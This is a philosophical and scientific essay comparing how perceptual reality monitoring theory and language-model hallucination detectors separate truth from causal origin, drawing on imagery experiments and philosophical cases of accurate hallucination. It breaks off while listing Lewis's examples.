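# Truth versus causal origin in reality monitors and hallucination detectors

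## Two questions about a representation: is it true, and what caused it?

Reality monitoring is the process by which a mind sorts its representations by their source. The outside world is causing some of them at this moment, while the mind produces others itself when it imagines, remembers or expects something. According to the perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM), a mechanism of this kind is what makes a perception conscious. Builders of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use a tool that looks related, called a hallucination detector. They mostly score it on how well it tells whether a model's statements are true. Truth and source usually go together, so it is easy to mistake a test of one for a test of the other, but something a mind imagines can turn out to be true, and a perception can misrepresent the object that caused it.

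*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial biographies to study how models acquire facts. Its sample entry is James Frida Zhu, who was born in Shanghai and lives in Cairo. Suppose somebody asks a language model for Zhu's birthplace, and its training data contained nothing about Zhu. It answers "Shanghai" because many of the people in that data come from there. The answer is true, but no fact about Zhu helped produce it. Now suppose a second model receives a document about Zhu whose writer mixed up the home and the birthplace. Asked the same question, this model answers "Cairo", which is false even though the model read the document correctly.

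A representation or statement is factually correct, or true, if it matches the facts, however it came about. Its causal origin, or provenance, is what produced it, either an outside source on which it depends or the system's own activity. An output that matches a source depends on it only if a different source would have led to a correspondingly different output.

### Four combinations

Vision has the same four cases, which philosophers worked out long before chatbots existed. Macpherson, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Hallucination*, warns against defining hallucination as inaccurate experience, for two reasons. First, a hallucination can be accurate, as when someone hallucinates a dagger and, by chance, a real dagger that looks the same is in the same place. Second, an inaccurate experience can be a case of seeing, which philosophers call an illusion. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two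 lines of equal length look unequal, even to viewers who know they are equal, but the viewers do see the lines.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **An outside source caused it** | Vision: someone looks at a dagger and sees it as it is. Text: a document gives Zhu's birthplace as Shanghai, and the model repeats it. | Vision: the equal Müller-Lyer lines look unequal. Text: a document gives the birthplace as Cairo, and the model repeats it. |
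| **The system's own activity caused it** | Vision: a hallucinated dagger happens to match a real one in the same spot. Text: with no document, the model guesses "Shanghai". | Vision: Macbeth hallucinates a dagger where there is none. Text: with no document, the model guesses "Rotterdam". |

The lucky guess is a *true confabulation*, a memory or statement that the system made up but that happens to be accurate. The repeated "Cairo" is a *faithful falsehood*, a false statement that the system correctly reproduced from its source.

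The table's rows are less tidy in practice than they look. Macpherson points out that many actual hallucinations are partial, as when someone sees the room accurately but hallucinates a cat on the carpet. Generated text can also mix origins. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a system that receives a hotel's name and price range and writes that the hotel, in San Diego, is moderately priced. The name and price come from the input, but the location does not. So the question about origin applies to the parts of an experience or a sentence, and a single answer for the whole can mislead.

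### The theory that needs a monitor

A first-order representation is about the world (there is a red dot over there), while a higher-order representation is about another representation (I am seeing a red dot). Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious when a suitable higher-order representation is directed at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* links this idea to the Transitivity Principle, which says that a conscious state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. Much of the motivation for these theories comes from perception that seems to occur without awareness. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing in a region of the visual field, yet guess with remarkable accuracy whether a grating there is horizontal or vertical. A higher-order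 theorist takes this to be a first-order representation with no higher-order representation directed at it. Some first-order theorists reply that such states are not rich enough to count as perceptions, some explain the difference between conscious and unconscious perception by whether the state is available to belief or only to movement, and a few insist that the states are conscious.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau developed perceptual reality monitoring (PRM), a higher-order theory in which a monitor called the discriminator sorts sensory signals and sends the result to the belief system. According to Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, a perception is conscious when the discriminator points the belief system to it as a reliable representation of the world right now.

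Michel's wording covers more than one property. The chapter introduces the theory as one about monitoring the "reliability" of sensory signals. It then says the discriminator's function is to stop internally generated signals from having the effects that externally caused ones should have, which is a matter of origin. We don't need to choose between these descriptions in ordinary cases, but we do for the cases in the table's unusual cells.

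Reliability is a third property, separate from truth and origin. A signal or process is reliable if its kind usually gets things right, even if it fails this time. An unreliable process may still succeed, as when a model guesses a birthday and has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. A process can also be reliable without being influenced by the facts it reports. If ninety-nine in a hundred people in some population were born in Shanghai, a model that always guessed "Shanghai" would be very reliable about birthplaces there, though no fact about the individual would have influenced any of its answers. Lewis (1980) argued in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* that a genuine link to the world doesn't have to work often. His example is an artificial eye with a loose wire that seldom makes contact but lets its owner see whenever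 it does.

### Where a model's words come from

A language model is a network of numerical settings, its *weights*, which training adjusts and which then normally stay fixed. The text that it receives on a given occasion is the *prompt*. Given a text $x$, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), written $P(\cdot \mid x)$. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made of $n$ tokens, *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, writes the probability of the whole answer as

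$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. A document in the prompt, an association in the weights and the general frequency of city names can all raise the same probability, and the resulting number does not show which of them did it.

Explanations for the public often stress that the model does not look anything up. A card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), an educational jigsaw puzzle, reads "The answer just comes from probabilities". A quiz item in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts research methods for non-experts, describes a chatbot that cannot search the web but gets an answer right. The option marked correct is that patterns from training produced an output that matched a true fact. This is correct, but it does not distinguish a model that has learned something about Zhu from one that has learned only how common various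 birthplaces are.

Zucchet and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they controlled everything the model read. They trained a small network on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer, and tested it on new wordings so that memory for exact sentences would not help. As a yardstick they used an ideal model that knows how common each attribute value is and nothing about any individual. Its average error (its loss, in the technical sense) equals the entropy of the distribution of values,

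$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of people with value $v$. Any model that does better must have picked up something about particular people. Training went through three phases. The network quickly learned the overall statistics, then stayed for a while at the level of the yardstick, and only then began to tie attributes to names. As this last kind of learning set in, so did overconfident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data, though with less confidence than the network showed about people it had met. The capacity to recall and the habit of making things up arrived together.

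Causal origin can be of two kinds. *Immediate origin* is dependence on the present input, such as the document in the prompt, and *training origin* is dependence on texts that the model met during training. Training origin is a useful category only if it is limited to answers that depend on training texts that stated the fact. Otherwise it covers everything a model writes, including the lucky guess about Zhu, which depends on texts about other people. When a model recalls Zhu's birthplace from a biography it trained on, the answer belongs in the top row of the table if training counts as an outside source, and in the bottom row if only the present input does. Human memory raises the same difficulty. Lewis describes someone whose hallucination reproduces a scene from long ago because visual memory shapes it. A real scene caused the experience, but the person is not seeing that scene now.

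Researchers have ways to pull the two origins apart, at least on average:

- They can make them conflict. *REFACT* (2026), a method for making models' reasoning stick to evidence, comes with one score for how far a model prefers the answer in the supplied text and another for how often it falls back on the original fact instead.
- They can remove the stored rival. The collection of 10,280 false facts behind *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) includes some with dates after the end of the model's training data, so that training left nothing for the prompt to override.
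- They can take away the document. For *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), researchers had six leading models answer questions about documents without showing them any. Chance alone would give about 3% correct overall, from yes/no and other two-way questions, but on those questions the models beat the 50% that coin-flipping would give, which points to memory.

The no-document test shows that some of the correct answers came from training, but not which ones, because a lucky guess of "yes" is identical to a remembered "yes".

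### What "hallucination" means

In psychology, "hallucination" is defined by a percept's origin. Ji and colleagues quote a definition on which a hallucination is a percept "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus" from outside the body, which doesn't require the percept to be wrong. Their survey extends the idea to text, where a model hallucinates in the *source-relative* sense when its output is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source it was given. *Faithfulness* is agreement of a generated text with that source, whether or not the source is true. Ji and colleagues distinguish it from factuality, which they measure against knowledge of the world.

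Many other writers use the word in a *factual* sense, for confident statements that are false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) opens with "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" and a model that gave three different wrong dates for one researcher's birthday. Scoring can remain factual even when the aim is to diagnose causes. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and ignored instructions, which is a step towards asking about origin. But on questions with a fixed answer, its hallucination rate is 100 minus the percentage correct, so a lucky guess doesn't count as a hallucination.

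In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to merging the two senses. They extend the source-relative sense to training data, so that a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with either its prompt or its training corpus. In their example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Paris has since hosted them, so the answer is false, but it is consistent with the training data and therefore not a hallucination. If a model is instead given a document that puts the 2024 games on Mars, the true answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt. Part of their argument is practical, since checking factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to agree on, whereas the prompt and the training data are at least definite bodies of text.

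That argument seems right, but faithfulness is different from causal origin. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the document, whatever caused the agreement. If a model ignored the document about Zhu and guessed "Cairo" for some other reason, its answer would be faithful even though the document played no part in producing it. A faithfulness score therefore comes closer to measuring origin than a truth score does, but it still doesn't measure it.

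### How to score a detector

Many detectors are *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. In a common form it takes a list of activations $h$ and returns a score between 0 and 1,

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into that range.

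The usual measure of a detector's success is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge similarly, by whether a scoring method ranks correct answers above plausible incorrect ones.

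A detector's AUROC depends on which answers count as positive. Suppose a detector gives the four text answers in the table these scores: 0.9 for "Shanghai" from the document, 0.7 for "Cairo" from the document, 0.6 for the guessed "Shanghai" and 0.2 for the guessed "Rotterdam". If true answers are the positives, the detector correctly ranks three of the four pairs of one positive and one negative, so its AUROC is 0.75. If answers from the document are the positives, it ranks all four pairs correctly and its AUROC is 1. If the test contained only the document's "Shanghai" and the guessed "Rotterdam", the AUROC would be 1 either way, and nobody could tell from it whether the detector was tracking truth or source.

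### Label, feature and content

Saying that a detector "tracks truth" can mean at least three things. One concerns the *label*, the property its builders used to sort the training examples. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses typical truth labels, pairing "Paris is the capital city of France" with a false version that names Germany instead. If an experimenter feeds such sentences to a model, the true and false ones all come from outside the model, so the label varies with truth while immediate origin stays constant.

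The *feature* is whatever the detector responds to. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, so burnt toast will set it off, although the people who test it care about fires. A probe trained on truth labels might respond to how familiar a sentence is, or to how strongly the model favours one continuation, if these lined up with truth in the training examples. Some gap between label and feature is hard to avoid, both for truth and for origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) notes that philosophers do not generally think of a belief's truth as a mental feature of it. On the traditional view that Macpherson sets out, a hallucination and a perception can be alike in every inner respect and differ only in their causes, so a monitor with access only to the inner state must rely on clues. For human vision, Dijkstra and colleagues conclude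 that no single factor unambiguously shows whether an experience comes from inside or outside.

The *content* of a verdict is what it means for the rest of the system. Michel says the discriminator's output has a content like "reflects the world as it is right now" or "is internally generated", and that it strongly disposes the subject to believe accordingly. A probe's score has no such role until somebody gives it one. Someone could record a score of 0.2 in a spreadsheet, use the same score to make a program withhold an answer, or feed it back into the model as a sign that the model had invented the answer.

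The label a monitor is trained on, the feature it responds to and the content of its output can differ. Michel traces the name "discriminator" to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real data, so the training label there is origin. Hallucination detectors are mostly trained on labels for truth. Under PRM, which property must the monitor respond to and pass on to belief: truth, reliability or causal origin? If it is causal origin, is that the immediate origin or origin through training? And which of these properties does a detector respond to and pass on when its builders have scored it only on truth?

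## What the monitor responds to in human vision

PRM starts from the problem that neurons in the visual system fire for many reasons besides the presence of the things they represent. Michel gives three examples. Cells that respond to faces also fire spontaneously, sometimes as fast as they do when a face is in view. When someone remembers five objects for ten seconds without seeing them, researchers can still read the objects' identities and locations from activity in visual areas. And when people expect a stimulus, activity representing it can begin before it appears. In none of these cases should the person conclude that the thing represented is in view. Similar patterns of activity therefore need to affect belief differently, and the discriminator is the mechanism that would sort them.

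### From signal to belief

Some signals are too weak or too brief to reach the discriminator, and others have no route to it. For example, it gets no direct input from the retina's output cells. The signals that do reach it either have an external cause or come from inside, as noise or as top-down activity, in which higher brain areas drive the visual areas during imagery, memory or expectation.

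The most important of the discriminator's cues, Michel suggests, may be the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how far current activity departs from the usual level of noise. A simple way to write this is

$$z = \frac{a - \hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}},$$

where $a$ is the current activity, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are estimates of the average and the spread of activity that noise alone would produce. A signal passes if $z$ exceeds some criterion. Michel thinks the discriminator more plausibly relies on fixed assumptions about noise than on continuous measurement of it. Much of the evidence for PRM comes from situations in which those assumptions would be wrong.

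Another cue is voluntary control, because signals that change with a person's intentions are more likely to be self-generated. But people also control what they see, by moving their eyes and directing their attention. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, point out that the intrusive images of post-traumatic stress disorder are involuntary, yet people still recognise them as internal. Predictability is also ambiguous. People can predict their own imagery because they produce it, but external objects are predictable too, because they obey physics and don't suddenly appear or vanish. If a polar bear suddenly appeared in someone's living room, its poor fit with everything else would be a reason to doubt that it was real.

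The brain uses its perceptual system to imagine as well as to perceive, so activity in that system can represent a real couch or an imagined one. A separate system for imagination could in principle avoid this ambiguity, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that it would have to duplicate everything that perception has learned. To imagine whether a couch will fit through a door, for example, a person needs to know how objects look as they turn. The perceptual system already contains that knowledge, so reusing it saves neural resources. Imagery usually has less detail and involves more control than perception, but neither difference always holds, so both give only graded evidence of whether the couch is real.

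On Michel's account, the discriminator outputs a *pointer* and a verdict. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that lets a program fetch data without copying them. The verdict is either that the state at that address reflects the world right now or that it is internally generated. If the state represents a red dot and the verdict is that it reflects the world, the belief system follows the pointer to that state, and the person becomes disposed to believe that a red dot is in view. This disposition persists even if somebody tells the person that there is no dot. Without a pointer, the brain may still use the information about the dot, but the person is unaware of seeing it and is not inclined to believe it is there.

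Lau and Michel place this mechanism in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The evidence Michel cites includes a study in which activity in the side of the prefrontal cortex distinguished items in view from items held in memory. Another study found that the visual cortex represented seen and remembered contents similarly, while the prefrontal cortex showed different rhythms for the two.

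### Three readings of the verdict

Descriptions of the theory differ on what would make the discriminator's verdict correct. Lau's formulation, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Lau’s Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, is that a first-order representation is "a reliable reflection of the external world right now". The same page says the discriminator separates "true perceptions of the world" from memory, fantasy and noise, which sounds more like a test of accuracy. Phillips and Brown's *In Consciousness We Trust*, a review of Lau's 2022 book of the same name, describes the monitor as determining, roughly, whether activity is noise or the effect of sensory stimulation, which is a matter of origin. Dijkstra and colleagues mix the two standards, writing that the mechanism infers whether signals "accurately reflect the external world, our internal imagination, or noise".

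These descriptions allow three readings of the verdict "real":

- **Origin:** it is correct if something in the environment is causing the first-order state at that moment.
- **Present reliability:** it is correct if signals of this kind, in the current conditions, usually represent the world correctly.
- **Accuracy:** it is correct if what the state represents is in fact so.

A high signal-to-noise ratio is evidence for all three candidates, so the cues can't show which one the monitor responds to. The verdicts that count as mistakes under the theory are a better guide.

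Michel's example of expectation supports the view that the monitor responds to causal origin. Someone who merely expects to see a dog should not come to believe that a dog is in front of them. Suppose the person has excellent grounds for expecting a dog behind a closed door, and there is one. The activity that represents the dog is accurate, and expectations with such good grounds are nearly always right. A monitor for accuracy or reliability should therefore pass the activity, so that the person seems to see the dog through the door. A monitor for origin should hold it back, as Michel's account requires, because the dog isn't causing it. Adding "right now" to the accuracy or reliability monitor's verdict wouldn't change the result, since the dog is there right now.

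A defender of the reliability reading could reply that top-down activity as a whole is a poor guide to what is in front of a person. That may be true, but top-down activity is a group of signals defined by their origin, so a monitor that used this fact would still need to recognise where a signal came from.

### Testing the readings on odd cases

The two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure are equal in length but look unequal, even to viewers who know this. The lines are causing the experience, so the verdict "real" is correct about origin but not about accuracy. Whether it is correct about reliability depends on what counts as the same kind of signal, since vision usually compares lengths well but does badly with this figure. Even if the visual system adds the apparent inequality, that inequality still depends on what is on the page, since swapping the arrowheads at the ends of the lines makes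 the other line look longer.

The illusion shows that the monitor doesn't respond to some of the best evidence about accuracy that the person has. This doesn't prove that the monitor's job is to detect origin, because an accuracy monitor could be making a mistake. Dijkstra and colleagues group "some visual illusions" with lucid dreams, as experiences that seem real while the person believes they have an internal source. This classification is strange for the Müller-Lyer figure, because a viewer who has measured the lines thinks they are equal, not that they are imaginary.

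Motion-induced blindness involves the opposite mistake. A bright yellow disc stays still on a screen while a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it, and the disc disappears from view. New and Scholl, whose explanation Michel adopts, compare the disc to a scotoma, a blind spot usually caused by damage to the retina. In their account, an item that stays still while the whole background moves behaves like a flaw in the eye, so the visual system discards it. This is an error by any of the three standards, because the disc is causing the signal, the signal is good, and the disc is still there.

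Images that stay fixed on the retina fade too. Researchers have produced them with contact lenses that carry a tiny projector, so the image follows every eye movement. Objects in the world don't usually do this, so Michel argues that the discriminator should reject the signal, and the image does disappear in most cases. Michel cites a review that found that a simpler explanation, that visual cells adapt to constant input, can't account for all the evidence. Whether rejecting the image counts as an error depends on what "outside" means. Light from the projector reaches the retina, but there is no object in the scene where the image appears to be. The shadows of blood vessels on the retina raise the same difficulty, since their source is outside the brain but inside the eye. The origin reading works only if an external source means something in the environment, and not just any input to the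 visual cortex.

Experiments with noise show how the monitor can fail when its estimates of noise are out of date. Rahnev and colleagues (2012) injected noise into the visual cortex, and participants became less accurate at a visual task but more confident. When the visual cortex is naturally more excitable just before a stimulus, people report more stimuli that aren't there, and they give higher ratings of confidence and visibility even when their accuracy at telling stimuli apart stays the same. Suppose the discriminator works with a noise average of 10 and a spread of 2, and passes anything with $z$ above 3. If the real average rises to 15 while the spread stays at 2, an activity level of 17 is ordinary noise, with a true $z$ of 1. The discriminator passes it because the old average gives a $z$ of 3.5.

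Michel explains blindsight as the reverse of this. Damage to the primary visual cortex reduces both noise and signal, but the discriminator keeps using its old estimates of the noise. In the same invented units, suppose noise now averages 3 with a spread of 1, and a stimulus raises activity to 9. The true $z$ is 6, a very clear signal, but the old estimates give −0.5. The person therefore reports seeing nothing, even though the brain has the information it needs for a good guess.

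Peripheral vision shows the difference between origin and reliability more clearly. People more often report stimuli that aren't there in the periphery, and they are too confident about what they see there. One explanation is that the discriminator underestimates how noisy peripheral vision is. If so, when it accepts a faint but real stimulus, its verdict is correct about the signal's origin but overestimates its reliability. The table compares the verdicts, including the one on the dog behind the door.

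| Case | What happens | Correct about origin? | Correct about present reliability? | Correct about accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer figure | Equal lines keep looking unequal | Yes | Depends on how broadly one defines the kind of signal | No |
| Motion-induced blindness | A disc on the screen disappears | No | No | No |
| Injected noise | Noise passes as a stimulus | No | No | No, except by luck |
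| Blindsight | A usable signal doesn't pass | No | No | No |
| Faint stimulus at the edge of vision | A weak signal passes too easily | Yes | No | Yes, if the report is right |
| Dog expected behind a door | The dog doesn't seem to be in view | Yes | No | No |

Three of the rows have the same answer throughout, so they can't help us choose between the readings, though they are among the main evidence for PRM. They do suggest that the monitor responds to something like strength relative to an assumed background. In unusual conditions, that relative strength no longer tracks origin, reliability or accuracy.

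### Confusing imagery with sight

Laboratory work on imagery tests the monitor more directly, because experimenters can control both what people imagine and what is on the screen. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to picture objects at a particular place on a wall, such as a red tomato, the example given in Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* Perky used a hidden magic lantern to project dim pictures of the same objects onto that place, and none of the participants noticed. Gershman's *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes the result as people falsely reporting the pictures as imagery.

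Perky's participants were wrong about the origin of what they experienced, and wrong to suppose that nothing was on the wall. They may not have been wrong about anything else, because a person who took the projected tomato for imagery could still describe its colour and shape correctly.

Later experiments struggled to repeat this. Most modern experiments use many trials, and once participants realise that real stimuli may appear, they start looking for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by giving each person only one trial with a real stimulus. Online participants imagined a grating, a pattern of tilted stripes, while they watched flickering noise, and after each trial they rated how vivid their imagery was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until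 it was about at the limit of visibility. For some people it had the tilt they were imagining, and for others it was perpendicular. Participants then answered "On the last trial, was there a grating presented on the screen?" They could reply that there was only noise and any grating was their imagination, or that there was a real grating, tilted left or right.

Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models of how people might decide. Let $X$ be the strength of the signal from the screen, $V$ the strength of the imagery, and $P$ the quantity that determines the answer. In each model, the person judges the grating to be real if $P$ exceeds a threshold $T$:

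$$\text{separate sources: } P = X$$

$$\text{Perky effect: } P = \alpha X - V$$

$$\text{mixed sources: } P = V + \alpha X$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the input. If people keep the sources separate, imagery should make no difference. If they discount what they intended to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, matching imagery should make a real grating harder to recognise. If the signals are added together, matching imagery should make people more likely to call the grating real, and those who call it real should also rate their imagery as more vivid. Imagery with a different tilt adds little, since it strengthens the evidence for another pattern.

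The results supported the mixed model. Among 272 participants, 41% of those with matching imagery judged the grating to be real, compared with 25% of those whose imagery had the other tilt. In the matching group, people who judged the grating real rated the vividness of their imagery at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who judged it imaginary. Participants might have rated the vividness of the real grating by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran the experiment again with no grating. They recruited people until 40 had wrongly reported one, which took 339 participants. Those 40 also rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did, at 2.8 compared with 2.29.

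Adding the signals together destroys information about where they came from. In the simulations, the threshold was 2.5. Imagery of strength 2.6 with nothing on the screen gives $P = 2.6$, and so does imagery of strength 1.6 with an input that contributes 1.0. Both cross the threshold, and the monitor can't tell from $P$ which one included an external input. On this model, the monitor responds to total strength, and it gets origin right most of the time only because imagery is usually weak.

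In the matching condition, people who judged the real grating to be imaginary had reported *more* vivid imagery on the earlier trials than those who judged it real (2.48 against 2.11). If everybody used the same fixed threshold, vivid imagers should have called it real more often. The difference was only just significant, so it may not mean much, but it would make sense if people with vivid imagery set a higher threshold. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the threshold can shift, which might also explain Perky's result. In 1910 people had little reason to expect a projected picture, so they may have demanded more evidence before calling one real.

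The question in this experiment was about what was on the screen, so a "yes" was correct if a grating was there, whatever had produced the person's experience. Every critical trial of the first experiment had a grating, and more of the people with matching imagery answered correctly. Yet Dijkstra and Fleming describe the result as a failure of reality monitoring, which makes sense only if the relevant standard is the origin of the experience, not the accuracy of the answer. Imagery had pushed some people towards a true answer that the grating alone would not have led them to give, which brings these cases close to accurate hallucination.

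*Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection* defends this kind of question by arguing that a "yes" implies an external source. Participants probably do mean that. But the experimenter checks only whether the grating was present, and a person can be right about that while being wrong about what caused their experience. In the second experiment, there was no grating, so every "yes" was wrong about both the grating's presence and the experience's cause. The most useful answers for separating truth from causal origin might have come from the 36 participants whom Dijkstra and Fleming excluded from the first experiment for reporting a grating with the wrong tilt, since something really was on the screen but the report about it was false.

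Other experiments have found the same shift with repeated trials. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) asked participants to imagine gratings while trying to detect barely visible ones. Imagining the same grating they were trying to detect made participants more likely to report seeing it, regardless of how much they expected it. People don't seem to notice this on individual trials. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) found that participants' confidence did not separate imagined signals from real ones.

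Dijkstra and colleagues then looked for the combined signal in the brain, in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). According to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails*, 26 people in a brain scanner looked for a faint pattern that was present on half the trials, while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. Vividly imagining the same pattern made them more likely to report it, even when the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, predicted whether a person would call the pattern real, correctly or not. When people said the pattern was real, activity in the anterior insula, further forward, rose along with fusiform activity. The researchers interpret the fusiform activity as a strength signal and the insula activity as a yes-or-no decision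 about that signal.

The scoring was again about presence, so a "yes" counted as correct if the pattern was on the screen. The brain result doesn't depend on the scoring, because it concerns what predicts the answer, which was the strength of the signal, whether it came from the screen or from imagination. This is still a correlation. Dijkstra told Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* that the team plans to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people take to be real, which is technically difficult. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the participants as deciding whether a stimulus "is actually present or whether it is just one's own imagination". Both can be true on a trial with matching imagery, because the pattern can be present while most of the signal comes from imagination.

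The monitor probably doesn't respond to strength alone, either. Dijkstra told Scientific American that somebody who imagined a pink elephant extremely vividly would probably still not think it was real. *Imagery* (2026), a theoretical article, makes a similar point against David Hume's view that people experience vivid appearances as real and faint ones as imaginary. It therefore defines "strength" more broadly, to include plausibility and controllability as well as vividness. This preserves the strength account, but plausibility is evidence about what is true of the world. A monitor that used it would be responding partly to the likely accuracy of a signal, even if its function was to detect origin.

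*Perceptual reality monitoring as higher-order inference on sensory precision*, a 2025 preprint, comes closest to the reliability reading. In statistics, precision is the inverse of variance, $1/\sigma^2$, so a precise signal varies little around its average. The preprint treats a judgement of reality as a higher-order evaluation of how precise a sensory signal is, and shows in simulations that this can reproduce many known effects of imagery and expectation. The simulations involved no new participants, so there were no new human judgements to score by either standard. They show that a reliability cue could produce these effects, but leave open whether the brain uses such a cue to estimate reliability for its own sake or to infer where a signal came from.

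### Objections to the theory

Phillips and Brown regard Lau's theory as a promising sketch that leaves important details unspecified. Lau says little about the computation beyond an analogy with machine learning, and it is unclear whether tags apply to the activity of single neurons, a whole population, or the entire visual hierarchy. This matters for the Müller-Lyer case because the monitor could in principle endorse the lines and reject their apparent lengths, or the reverse, if the two can be tagged separately, but not if the whole scene receives a single tag.

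Imagery is a bigger problem. A monitor that only separated noise from external signals would need just two verdicts, but people also remember and imagine, and these experiences differ from each other. Phillips and Brown ask whether one decision sorts all of them, or whether similar computations happen in several places. In the imagery experiments, participants who correctly judged their grating to be imaginary still rated its vividness, so they were presumably conscious of it. The threshold for seeming real therefore can't also be the threshold for being conscious. Lau could restrict the theory to conscious *perception* and explain imagery some other way. Alternatively, a pointer with the verdict "internally generated" might be enough for conscious imagery, which Michel's version seems to allow. Or imagery might get a weak endorsement that other information then overrides.

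Phillips and Brown also ask about animals that lack a prefrontal cortex. These animals presumably have sensory systems as noisy as those of humans, yet they cope. If they filter out noise in some other way, it is unclear why that mechanism wouldn't make them conscious too, or why humans would need a different one. Dijkstra and colleagues' argument about couches and doorways may partly answer this, since an animal that never reuses its perceptual system to imagine things has no imagery to confuse with reality. But it would still have sensory noise, which is the problem Phillips and Brown raise.

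Extending the theory beyond vision is also difficult. Lau suggests that pointers work partly because neighbouring places in the visual cortex represent similar stimuli, but smell has no such orderly map. Lau replies that the computation depends on how neurons connect, so it would be the same if somebody scrambled the positions of neurons in the visual system but kept their connections. Phillips and Brown doubt that this is enough. They also see no obvious role for reality monitoring in conscious thought, if there is something it is like to think about, for example, calculus.

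Phillips and Brown question the evidence from blindsight. A patient who says "I saw nothing" may have had a faint experience and been cautious about reporting it. Lau accepts that this bias affects many studies of unconscious perception, but relies on two studies of a blindsight patient known as GY. In one, the experimenters asked GY to say where a stimulus was *not*, and when it was in the blind part of his visual field, he named its actual location more often than chance. In the other, GY bet on whether his own answers were right, and his bets were a worse guide to his accuracy when the stimulus was in the blind part. Phillips and Brown don't see why caution and weak awareness couldn't explain these results too.

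Phillips argued at length in 2021 that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, and Michel and Lau replied the same year. Michel's chapter offers part of an answer. PRM predicts a strict criterion in blindsight, because the discriminator is applying an outdated estimate of noise. The disagreement is then about whether the criterion affects only what patients are willing to say, in which case they may be seeing something, or operates in the discriminator and so determines whether they have an experience at all. Reports and bets alone can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because both predict good guesses with low confidence. Blindsight is therefore compatible with PRM, but supports it less strongly than it first appears to.

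More generally, Herzog and Doerig argue in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons* that reality monitoring can be implemented without consciousness, so the theory might leave consciousness without a function. Phillips and Brown similarly find it easy to conceive of a system that has such a monitor but no experience, and they credit Lau with not claiming to have solved this problem. If these doubts are justified, PRM could correctly explain how people tell sight from imagery without explaining why seeing is conscious.

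## Accurate hallucinations and true confabulations

In Dijkstra and Fleming's first experiment, imagery helped some people correctly report that a grating was on the screen, but the screen also contributed to their experience. Philosophers have invented purer cases, in which a person's experience matches the scene in front of them but they aren't seeing it. In some of these cases the scene causes the experience, so a useful definition of origin must require more than an outside cause.

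### Scenes that cause matching experiences

Lewis starts from a simple rule: a person sees if the scene before their eyes causes a matching visual experience. The content of an experience is, roughly, the belief it tends to produce, and the experience matches the scene as far as that content is correct. The rule therefore asks for both truth and a cause. It rightly excludes the hallucination that reproduces a scene from long ago, because the old scene is no longer before the person's eyes. But three other cases satisfy the rule, and Lewis denies that the person sees in any of them:

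- A wizard casts a spell that makes the person in front of him hallucinate at random. By chance, the person hallucinates a wizard casting a spell.
- A blind person has electrodes in the brain that, whenever they are on, produce an experience of one particular sort of landscape. A light meter on the person's head switches them on if the scene is bright enough. One day the person happens to face just such a landscape in good light.
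- Somebody has taken a person's brain out of the skull, stretching the nerves and blood vessels without cutting them, and put it in front of the person's eyes. The brain is hallucinating at random and happens to produce an image of a brain just like itself.

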